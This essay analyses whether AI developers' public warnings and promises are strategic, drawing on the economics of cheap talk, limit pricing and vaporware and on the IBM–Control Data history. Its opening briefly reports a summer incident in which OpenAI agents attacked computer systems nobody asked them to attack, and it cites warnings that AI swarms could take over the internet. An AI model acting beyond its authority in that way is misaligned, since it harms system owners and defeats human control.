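# Strategic pessimism and optimism in public statements by leading AI developers

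## What do AI developers claim, and who is listening?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their executives often speak in public about what these models cost, how dangerous they are, and what they can and cannot do. Some observers take these statements as honest reports, while others see them as attempts to discourage competitors, steer legislation or attract investors.

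*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, drew both readings within days. In the essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which its models gain capabilities (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company they hit. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek similar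 terms with authoritarian ones. Model training would continue under these proposals.

David Sacks, who had been the White House "AI czar" until March and still chaired the president's science council, responded by the next day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. The blogger Rod Trent was blunter, writing in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a lasting barrier against competitors. The media scholar Dave Karpf took a less common position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei's worry was genuine,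 but still concluded that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Cost, risk and capability

The developers' public claims fall into three kinds, each with a pessimistic and an optimistic version. Strategic pessimism stresses high costs, grave risks or hard limits, while strategic optimism stresses rapid progress, large markets or manageable risks. In both cases the emphasis serves the speaker, but neither label implies that the claim is false.

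Some claims concern the cost of building a frontier model and whether the investment will pay off. In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in New Delhi that it would be "totally hopeless" for a small team with about $10 million to compete with OpenAI in training such models, though he added that it was their job to try anyway. Optimistic claims emphasize potential revenue. By September 2026, as Karpf noted, Anthropic was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue available if every possible customer bought.

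Amodei was pessimistic about risk in the September essay. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI had been more optimistic in June 2026. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, it argued that society could make AI safe by building guardrails, much as it had introduced seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences for cars.

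Claims about capability can stress progress or limits. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor reported. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, stresses the limits. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that AMI Labs is developing "world models" meant to do both.

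A single statement often mixes these kinds. Warning that a machine might seize power implies that the machine is, or soon will be, very capable, so pessimism about risk usually comes with optimism about capability. OpenAI openly combined the two in its June statement. It forecast that AI would be designing and training its own successors by March 2028, treated this as a goal, and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.

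### The audiences

Six groups have reason to act on AI developers' public statements: rivals, investors, governments, customers, recruits and the general public. Economists divide rivals into incumbents, which are already in the market, and entrants, which are deciding whether to come in. Entry deterrence is conduct by an incumbent that makes an entrant expect a loss and stay out. Altman's remark in New Delhi would count as entry deterrence if it led a start-up to give up, whatever he intended.

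A developer that cared only about its own profit would want these groups to believe rather different things.

| Audience | What the developer would want it to believe | Where that wish runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and entrants | Catching up costs too much and will not pay | Investors need to hear that the market is vast, and a vast market draws entrants |
| Investors | Progress is fast and the leaders will keep their lead | Governments may meet talk of great power with strict rules |
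| Governments | The danger is grave, and the leading firms' own practices are the right standard | Customers and voters hear about the danger too |
| Customers | The product is powerful, reliable and safe today | Warnings about loss of control suggest otherwise |
| Recruits | No work matters more, and no company does it more responsibly | Staff who believe the warnings may demand restraint, or leave |
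| The public | The benefits are near and the company deserves trust | Fear raises support for limits on the company itself |

Some critics think that talk of danger avoids most of these conflicts. Trent argued that a single sentence about danger can serve valuation, recruiting and lawmaking. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and a strong supporter of open-source AI, listed similar incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that alarm burdens competitors with regulation, attracts attention easily, lets the speaker play the saviour, and impresses investors, since a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Claims of rapid progress also serve more than one audience. The same growth suggests a 30-trillion-dollar market to shareholders and gives legislators a reason to hurry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei told governments that models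 which could hardly program at all four years earlier now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms, and that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up.

The conflicts in the right-hand column are nevertheless real. Days before the September essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because it terrifies the public and harms the industry. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions to build ever larger models may not be the best pitch to investors, in which case a slowdown would please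 shareholders as well as people worried about AI.

How much these listeners should learn from a statement depends partly on what it costs to make. A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer something only the sender knows, such as a company's true costs or how worried its engineers are. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the same whether it is true or false and that nobody can check. Most forecasts of catastrophe or abundance are cheap talk when an executive makes them, and economists have worked out when cheap talk can still influence a rival. A costly signal is an act that would cost a sender who lacks the trait being signaled more than one who has it.

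Amodei's offer to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic might qualify as a costly signal. A careless company has more to hide than a careful one, so giving evaluators the same access should hurt it more. The signal only works if the evaluators are free to report what they find. Karpf doubted they would be, arguing that evaluators who had desks at Anthropic but earned a fraction of its salaries would end up applying for jobs there. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named.

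### Truth, belief and benefit

Debate over such statements often conflates three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it benefits the speaker. Answering one does not settle the others. A chief executive can sincerely believe a false warning that happens to raise the share price, or repeat a true warning without believing it.

In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The next day *New Scientist* judged the fears overblown. Researchers at Cornell University later tested how credible the model's output seemed on a ten-point scale, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. A half-sized version that OpenAI released that August scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. This is decent evidence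 that withholding the full model once the half-sized one was out prevented little deception. Because the test compared two large versions, it doesn't show how much harm the whole GPT-2 family could do. It also doesn't show what OpenAI's staff believed in February, before anyone had run the test, or whether the company gained from the publicity.

A person's beliefs and the benefits of stating them can also reinforce each other. Ng described people who begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist, then continue because they want to stay consistent with their past statements. Someone who became alarmist this way would pass any test of sincerity. Ng concluded that motives are hard to guess and that people should debate policies on their merits.

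Both sides have interests at stake. LeCun's doubts about language models suit a company that is building an alternative to them. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, answered Amodei's call with the advice to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report carried by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist. Dismissing claims because of the speaker's self-interest would rule out almost everyone in the debate.

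### Who holds which view

Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, while he was still in the White House. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts to favour the regulated industry's interest over the public's. The charge needs evidence about what officials did as well as what Anthropic wanted, because a company can ask for favourable rules without getting them.

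Sacks also disputes the warnings themselves. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In late November 2026 he also criticised a proposed compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which safety rules would apply to a model. He argued that setting it too low would impose costs on smaller developers and favour well-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

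LeCun shares the conclusion, but his account of Amodei's motives has shifted. On 1 October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings but is wrong. On 22 November he accused Amodei of having exaggerated AI's dangers since the days of GPT-2 in order to outlaw open-source models and keep control of the technology. (That worry mainly concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei had told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that a developer can monitor and withdraw a model it hosts, but can do neither once the model has been released.) Both accounts could be true if Amodei fears AI and also wants his rivals' products banned, but they require different evidence. LeCun's view of the danger itself has been consistent. He blames the Hugging Face incident on badly built test environments. In Seoul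 he said that AI improves gradually and field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Another group of critics thinks that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm happening now. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies answered bad news by asking for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with hypothetical dangers. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction risk and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly this sequence of events, and he concedes that the executives more likely seized on a story that worked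 than planned it together. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also says that talk of catastrophe distracts from job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

These critics and Sacks agree that the alarm is self-serving but disagree about its effect on regulation. Sacks thinks it produces too much, and Kayser-Bril thinks it produces too little. Both could be right if it encourages rules on training very large models while weakening rules on how businesses use existing models. Some people want firm regulation but do not want the leading companies to write it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, and Karpf both took that position in the week of Amodei's essay.

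Anthropic's defenders hold that the warnings are sincere. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", given how much the company agreed with the administration (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman publicly took the company's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Defenders can also point out that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing on the dangers of superhuman AI before any of today's frontier developers existed, and that OpenAI's founders gave safety as a reason for starting it as a non-profit in 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply worried, and neither runs a company that sells frontier models.

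This history rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. It is less useful for explaining why an executive repeats the warning in a given month. Defenders also point out that Meta and others long avoided such warnings, which would be odd if warnings sold products so well. But Meta was giving away its model weights and stood to lose if public alarm led to regulation, so self-interest could also explain its silence.

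The timing of these statements doesn't settle whether they are strategic, either. Amodei published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money and, if the critics' theory is right, should have been stoking fear. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings and announced preliminary filings to go public. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype quoted by The Star, thought this looked like "pre-IPO marketing". But by Amodei's account, AI also began to speed up its own development that year, and someone who was simply frightened by that would have spoken up at about the same time.

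## When can a statement keep a rival out?

An incumbent that wants a market to itself has a strong incentive to describe it as costly and unrewarding. Entrants know this, so they should discount what the incumbent says. Any founder who heard Altman's "totally hopeless" remark in New Delhi could see that OpenAI would benefit if founders believed it. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to work out when a sensible rival would still change its plans because of what an incumbent says or does. Price cuts are easier to explain than statements because they cost the incumbent money, which statements usually don't.

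### What a low price can reveal

Limit pricing means charging less than the most profitable price in order to keep entrants out. It can work if the incumbent knows something that the entrant does not, such as its own production costs. A low price can then be a costly signal of low costs, because a high-cost firm would find it too expensive to copy. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) argues that a rational entrant who knew everything about the incumbent would ignore its current price, so the incumbent would have no reason to lower it. An entrant cares about the competition it will face after it enters, and by then the incumbent can set a new price.

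Suppose the number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price. A low-cost incumbent, which makes each unit for 2, earns the most by charging 6. It sells 4 units at a margin of 4, for a profit of 16. A high-cost incumbent, which makes each unit for 4, earns the most by charging 7, for a profit of 9. An entrant would make money against the high-cost firm but lose money against the low-cost one. Entry would reduce the high-cost firm's later profits by 4.

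If the low-cost firm charges 6, the high-cost firm will copy it, giving up 1 today (it earns 8 instead of 9) to protect 4 tomorrow. The entrant then learns nothing from a price of 6. At a price of 5, the high-cost firm would earn only 5, so copying would cost it 4, the full value of keeping the entrant out. The low-cost firm still earns 15 at that price, just 1 less than its best. It can prove that its costs are low by charging slightly less than 5, and it will do so if entry would cost it noticeably more than 1. Economists call this a separating outcome, because the two kinds of firm behave differently and so reveal their costs. In a pooling outcome, they behave alike and the entrant cannot tell them apart.

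*Advertising and limit pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988) proved a general version of this result. The low-cost firm acts as if its costs were even lower than they are. In the example, 5 is the price that a monopolist with no production costs would choose. The incumbent in the paper's model can also advertise. It spends more than usual on advertising that attracts customers, but nothing on advertising that doesn't.

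A separating price keeps out only entrants that would have lost money anyway, because the entrant learns the truth and chooses as it would have with full information. To keep out an entrant that would have made a profit, the incumbent needs a pooling outcome, and Bagwell and Ramey show that pooling is impossible if the entrant's initial beliefs already favour entry. This is why Roberts and Milgrom found that entry under limit pricing may be less likely, equally likely, or more likely than under full information. Mirman and Matthews (1983), in *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, add random swings in demand, so that a price gives the entrant only statistical evidence about what the incumbent knows. They derive conditions under which the threat of entry leads to limit pricing and a lower probability of entry.

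### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk can inform even though making the statement has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must choose between giving a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people find it miserable, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so much better that everyone wants it, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

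*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like the company to think it is 0.1 higher than it is, because a larger exaggeration would get her a job she cannot do. Exact statements of her ability would not be credible, because the company would subtract 0.1 from whatever she said, and she would add another 0.1 to make up for it.

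Sally can still credibly make two vague statements, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The company assumes her ability is the average of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the company to think it is 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so she has no preference between the statements, assuming that estimates equally far above and below 0.4 are equally bad for her. She prefers the lower statement if her ability is below 0.3 and the higher one if it is above, so she tells the truth in both cases. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these vague statements would not be credible.

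Crawford and Sobel proved that a speaker using cheap talk always reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and that the speaker can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

An incumbent that wants to keep rivals out, whatever entry really costs, is like the Sally who always wants the better-paid job, so rivals have no reason to believe its unsupported claims about cost. But a vague warning about danger could be informative even when the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, because two AI developers may compete for customers, but neither wants an accident that would ruin them both.

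A listener can also ignore cheap talk, and if everyone ignores it, the speaker has no reason to make it meaningful. Economists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin think people rarely behave this way when they share a language and have interests in common. In their view, listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than the theory predicts. A bluff that would fail against the calculating rival in these models might therefore work on a real start-up.

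### One market, three prices for a lie

A small example shows how much a statement's ability to keep a rival out depends on the cost of lying. The rival would earn 15 in a new market, before paying an entry cost of either 10 or 20. It believes the cost is 20 with probability 0.4. The incumbent knows the true cost, gains 8 if the rival stays out, and must publicly say that the cost is 10 or that it is 20.

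Without any information, the rival expects entry to cost 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 and to earn a profit of 1, so it enters. It would break even if costs of 10 and 20 were equally likely, because the expected cost would then be 15. The incumbent's claim can therefore keep the rival out only if it raises the rival's estimate of the probability that entry costs 20 from 0.4 to at least 0.5.

If lying carries no penalty, the claim cannot keep the rival out. Suppose the rival believed any claim that the cost was 20. An incumbent that knew the cost was 10 would then claim 20 and gain 8. Since the incumbent would claim 20 whatever the true cost, the rival's estimate would stay at 0.4 and the rival would enter.

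If a lie costs 9, the incumbent never lies, because lying would gain it only 8. The rival can therefore believe a claim of 20 and stay out, and it enters when it hears 10. The incumbent benefits, and so does the rival, because the statement keeps it out only when entry would be a mistake. The rival earns 5 in the six cases out of ten where entry is profitable and avoids a loss of 5 in the other four, so its average rises from 1 to 3.

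If the penalty is 5, the incumbent will not always be honest, because a lie that the rival believed would gain it 8 and lose it only 5. But if it always lied, the rival would learn nothing from the claim and would enter, so the incumbent would incur the penalty and gain nothing. In the only stable outcome, the incumbent sometimes lies and the rival sometimes enters.

Let *q* be the probability that an incumbent facing a true cost of 10 claims 20. The rival is willing both to enter and to stay out only if the claim leaves it at exactly even odds:

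0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*) = 1/2, so *q* = 2/3.

Let *e* be the probability that the rival enters after hearing 20. The incumbent is willing both to lie and to tell the truth only if the expected gain from a lie equals its cost:

8 × (1 − *e*) = 5, so *e* = 3/8.

The incumbent thus lies two times in three when its cost is 10, and the rival enters after three in eight claims that the cost is 20. Rasmusen (1997), in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, found the same structure in a model of an incumbent that disguises a large market by keeping its own profits low. In his formula, the frequency of bluffing equals the odds that entry is unprofitable, multiplied by the rival's loss from a mistaken entry and divided by its profit from a good one. With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.4 / 0.6) × (5 / 5), which is also two thirds.

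This formula does not include the size of the penalty, so raising the penalty from 5 to 7 does not change how often the incumbent lies. But when the incumbent claims 20, the rival now enters only one time in eight.

| Cost of a lie | How often the incumbent claims 20 when the truth is 10 | How often the rival enters after a claim of 20 | Entry overall | Rival's average profit | Incumbent's average gain |
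|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | Always | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 in 3 | 3 in 8 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 8 | 30% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 9 | Never | Never | 60% | 3 | 3.2 |

The rival enters least often when the penalty for lying is high but lying is still worthwhile for the incumbent. With a penalty of 5, the rival misses a profitable entry a quarter of the time and avoids an unprofitable one equally often, so on average the claims neither help nor hurt it. Customers who would have gained from competition are worse off. The incumbent does best when the penalty is too high for lying to be worthwhile, because the rival then believes it when entry really is expensive. For this reason, a developer that invites outside audits of its claims may be acting in its own interest.

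The rival's starting beliefs matter as much as the penalty, because it is much easier to preserve a rival's pessimism than to create it. If the rival had given a cost of 20 a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.4, it would have expected a cost of 16 and stayed out without hearing anything. The incumbent could then claim 20 every time, even with no penalty for lying, and the rival would have no reason to change its mind. Rasmusen's model has a similar region in which bluffing always succeeds.

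For most real statements, lying has some drawback for the speaker, but not enough to rule it out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) lists several such drawbacks: someone may check later and impose a penalty, falsifying the evidence takes effort, and many people dislike lying. In Kartik's model, almost every speaker exaggerates and the listener allows for it, so exaggeration fools nobody on average. But the listener would also discount the plain truth, so an honest speaker would seem to be describing something less impressive than it is. Stock analysts at firms with business ties to the companies they rate face this problem, since clients expect inflated recommendations. Executives forecasting the power or cost of AI may well face it too.

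### Announcing products that do not exist

Some product announcements may be such bluffs. Critics of the computer industry have often accused incumbents of scaring off competitors with vaporware, which is a product announced long before it exists or can be delivered. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, asked whether the tactic could work on entrants who know about it. In Haan's model, an incumbent sells a durable product today, and only the incumbent knows whether it will have a new version ready for the next period. Entry is profitable only if there is no new version.

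Incumbents with a new version and incumbents without one end up behaving identically. An entrant stays out if it thinks a new version is likely enough, given the cost of entry, even though it knows that some of these incumbents don't have one. Haan proves in the *Supplemental Materials* to the paper that there is no separating outcome, in which the two kinds of incumbent would behave differently. This is partly because customers pay less for today's product if they are sure that a better one is coming, so an incumbent that has a new version also gains from leaving them in doubt.

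By Haan's formulas, if a new version is as likely as not, the possibility of bluffing leaves customers' expected benefit about 6 percent lower than if everyone knew the truth. But it also makes research more attractive, because a project that fails in private can still deter entry. An incumbent may therefore undertake research it would otherwise have skipped, so Haan judges the overall effect on welfare to be ambiguous.

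In Haan's model, an incumbent either has a new version or does not. If incumbents differed instead in how much a new version would cost them to develop, those with middling costs would probably be the most likely to bluff. A firm with low costs can deliver what it promises, and one with very high costs may find bluffing too expensive. A firm with middling costs is similar enough to a low-cost firm to gain from imitating it, because it could plausibly build the product, though not by the date it gives.

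Silence can also keep a rival out. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses a market in which neither firm is sure that a new product will sell, but each has a private estimate. An announcement by an incumbent known for good forecasts would suggest that the product will sell, which might draw the rival in. If early publicity would barely raise demand, such an incumbent does better to say nothing and launch by surprise ("suddenware"). An incumbent with poor forecasting ability reveals less by announcing, so it may declare plans it does not intend to carry out. Honest announcements come from good forecasters whose customers respond strongly to early news. They can occur even if a false announcement carries no later penalty, because the firm weighs the effect on demand against the effect on the rival.

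### When investors are listening too

A public statement reaches rivals and investors at the same time. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that this can make talk either more or less believable. In the paper's model, one speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each of two listeners then chooses an action. In private, the speaker is credible to a listener only if, in each situation, the speaker does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. In public, this condition has to hold only for the total of the speaker's gains and losses from both audiences.

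Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that faces a potential entrant and the capital market. If the firm spoke only to the entrant, it would always be discouraging, so the entrant would ignore it. If it spoke only to investors, it would have reason to be truthful. When the firm speaks publicly and cares more about investors, their presence keeps its statements honest and the entrant can learn from what it says, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If the firm cares more about keeping the entrant out, its wish to mislead the entrant makes its public statements useless to investors too, which they call subversion.

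In the entry example, suppose that lying carries no penalty of its own but that investors also hear the claim. If they believe that entry costs 20, they infer that the incumbent's next product will be expensive too, and their loss of confidence costs the incumbent 10. An incumbent that knows entry costs 10 would gain 8 by deceiving the rival in private but would end up 2 worse off if it told the same lie in public.

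That alone does not make a public claim of 20 useful to the rival. If investors withdraw the same 10 when the cost really is 20, an honest incumbent also loses 2 by saying so. It therefore stays silent, and the rival enters. For the claim to be credible, an honest firm must lose less investment by making it than a dishonest one. This could happen if investors would soon have discovered truly high costs from the firm's accounts, so that admitting them early loses it only 3. The honest firm then gains 5 by claiming 20, the dishonest one loses 2, and the rival can believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, since the firm would have misled either audience if it had spoken to them separately.

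Investors may also like the claim. Once a company has paid to enter a market, it benefits if others face a high entry cost, so its shareholders will be glad to hear about what Trent called a moat. In that case the claim helps the incumbent with both rivals and investors, and investors give it no reason to be honest. Whether the stock market discourages a developer from exaggerating training costs therefore depends on whether shareholders see those costs as a barrier to competitors or as an expense they will have to keep paying.

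Companies also reveal information by what they do. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied how a firm raises money when a competitor can observe the terms. Earlier work had focused on how firms reveal their quality to investors through their choice of financing. When a competitor is also watching, firms of different quality often choose the same financing in every reasonable outcome. They do so when concealing their quality gives them higher profits, on average, in competition with that rival.

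Some statements, such as audited accounts, cannot easily be false, but a company may still be free to withhold them. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates Wagenhofer's 1990 results on this case. In the model, only the company knows its value. It can publish the figure or stay silent, and a competitor will attack if it believes the value is above some threshold. Full disclosure is always one possible outcome, because investors may assume the worst about a company that stays silent.

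A company can also hide both bad news and fairly good news. Suppose that values run evenly from 0 to 100, the competitor attacks at 70 or above, and an attack costs the company 50. In one possible outcome, the company stays silent if its value is below 30 or between 70 and 80. Investors who hear nothing estimate the average of these values, which is 30, and the competitor doesn't attack. A company worth 75 prefers being valued at 30 to announcing its value and being left with 25 after an attack. A company worth 90 announces its value because it keeps 40 even after an attack. Companies with good news can hide it only because companies with bad news are silent too. Suijs adds that if publishing carries even a small fixed cost, full disclosure is no longer a stable outcome.

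Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to a second audience. In Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, participants sent one or more receivers messages that did not directly affect payoffs. The messages conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages. Adding another audience also changed communication between the sender and the original receiver. These results support the basic logic, but the participants knew the payoffs exactly, while a start-up can only guess how much an incumbent has at stake with its investors.

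### What a deterrence story needs

The incumbent has to know something that the rival does not. This condition is harder to meet when several companies share the same knowledge. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Ramey 1991) extends the analysis of Roberts and Milgrom to a market with several incumbents that all know the industry's costs, and finds that they cannot coordinate a deception. The entrant sees each incumbent's price, and in the most plausible separating outcome (one in which prices reveal costs), the incumbents do not distort their prices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all know roughly what it costs to train a frontier model. If one of them overstated the figure, the others' behaviour could reveal the exaggeration, unless they all exaggerated together.

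The speaker must also stand to lose something if the claim is false, through lawsuits, lost customers, damaged credibility or the reaction of another audience. Otherwise the claim can at most preserve pessimism that the rival already had. An executive who says that competing is hopeless and turns out to be wrong faces no obvious penalty. A false statement in a securities filing can lead to legal action, so a rival has more reason to take the filing seriously.

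The rival must be unable to check the claim before deciding whether to enter. When the penalty for lying is 5, a rival that hears a claim of 20 thinks the two costs equally likely and expects to make nothing by entering. If it could find out the truth, it would earn 5 half the time and stay out otherwise, so an investigation would be worth up to 2.5. In AI, the rival might investigate by doing a small training run, reading published research carefully or talking to an incumbent's former engineer. This condition is hard to combine with the previous one, since a liar is penalized only if someone eventually discovers the lie. Deterrence works best with claims that nobody can check today but that people can check later, such as a product's release date.

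Finally, the rival's decision has to depend on the claim. If the entrant in the example expected to earn 25, it would enter at either cost, and if it expected to earn 9, it would enter at neither. Some entrants don't base the decision on the product's profits. For example, a company that trains AI models to protect its search or advertising business may go ahead even if it expects to lose money on the models. Statements that lead to regulation don't need to persuade the rival, because a rule can raise its costs whether or not it believed the argument. A warning of danger may even encourage the rival to enter, if the rival takes it as evidence that the technology works.

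## Did early announcements by IBM and Microsoft deter competitors?

Much of the evidence on vaporware comes from lawsuits against IBM and Microsoft. Plaintiffs accused both companies of promising products early so that customers would wait for them instead of buying something better already on sale. The suits revealed internal documents that economists would not otherwise have seen. But the lawyers chose which ones to quote, and none of the five lawsuits described below ended with a finding that an announcement was knowingly false.

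The accusation also differs from the situation in Haan's model, where an announcement keeps a rival from entering the market. Control Data and Digital Research, the rivals in the two best-known episodes, had already built their products, so an announcement could hurt them only by influencing their customers.

### IBM and Control Data

In August 1963 Control Data, a much smaller company than IBM, announced the 6600, the fastest computer of its day. Within a week IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., sent a memo asking how IBM had lost "our industry leadership" to a team of 34 people "including the janitor", as the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign* recounts. IBM introduced its System/360 family of computers on 7 April 1964, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*. That year it also announced the Model 92, a top-of-the-range machine that was supposed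 to match the 6600.

IBM never built the Model 92. In November 1964 it announced a scaled-down version, the Model 91, and it delivered the first one to NASA in October 1967. IBM made about 15 and kept four of them. These dates and figures come from *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a compilation of mostly secondary sources by the blogger michalbrennek. The museum's statement that IBM never shipped its "6600 killer" is therefore true of the Model 92 but not the Model 91.

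Around the time Control Data sued, Time's *Computers* reported that many potential buyers had held off after IBM's announcement and that Control Data had lost "as many as 50 sales". Control Data sold about a hundred 6600s between 1964 and 1972, at $7 million to $10 million each, according to *Thirty four people including the janitor* (michalbrennek, 2026). Losing 50 sales would therefore have cut its orders by about a third, at a cost of $350 million to $500 million. Fifty is the upper estimate, however, and some customers who hesitated may have bought a 6600 later. Time also reported that debugging the 6600 took longer than expected and that Control Data was losing money as a result, so the machine's own problems may have put off some buyers. Control Data probably did lose orders because of IBM's announcement, but nobody has shown how many.

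Control Data sued IBM in December 1968, accusing it of monopolisation. The complaint included a page headed "Paper Machines and Phantom Computers". Reason's *IBM* (1974) counts a dozen antitrust suits against IBM in these years. The parties settled in January 1973. IBM sold Control Data a data-processing subsidiary for about $16 million, though analysts valued it at about $60 million. IBM also agreed to buy some $30 million of research, pay $15 million in legal fees and stay out of the data-processing services business for six years. michalbrennek puts the settlement's total value at about $80 million. The museum puts it at more than $600 million, which is far more than the listed terms add up to, and michalbrennek traces that figure to the damages Control Data originally claimed.

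Under the settlement, Control Data also destroyed its computerised index to IBM's internal documents, including the roughly 75,000 legal analyses the index held. Government lawyers had been relying on the index for their own case against IBM, filed in January 1969, which included a charge of premature announcements. They still had access to the documents, but these ran to tens of millions of pages. The trial began in 1975 and was unfinished when the Justice Department dropped the case as "without merit" on 8 January 1982, so no court decided whether IBM had announced its top machines in bad faith. In a separate suit, a federal court in California found in 1978 that there was "nothing knowingly false" about IBM's announcement of a different product.

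Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood, three economists who had worked on IBM's defence, argued in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983) that early announcements help competition. In a passage quoted in *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), they said that a company that states in good faith what it expects to deliver gives buyers and competitors useful information, even if it later fails to deliver. They thought only a deliberate falsehood could harm competition, and that this was "highly improbable" because a company caught lying would lose its credibility and then its sales.

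The history of the Model 91 gives this defence some support. IBM's engineers presented three conference papers on the design of the Model 92 in 1964, and the Model 91 introduced an important method for executing instructions out of order. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would hardly have needed either. The memo shows that Watson badly wanted to beat Control Data, which would explain a bluff or an honest but rushed project with an over-optimistic schedule equally well.

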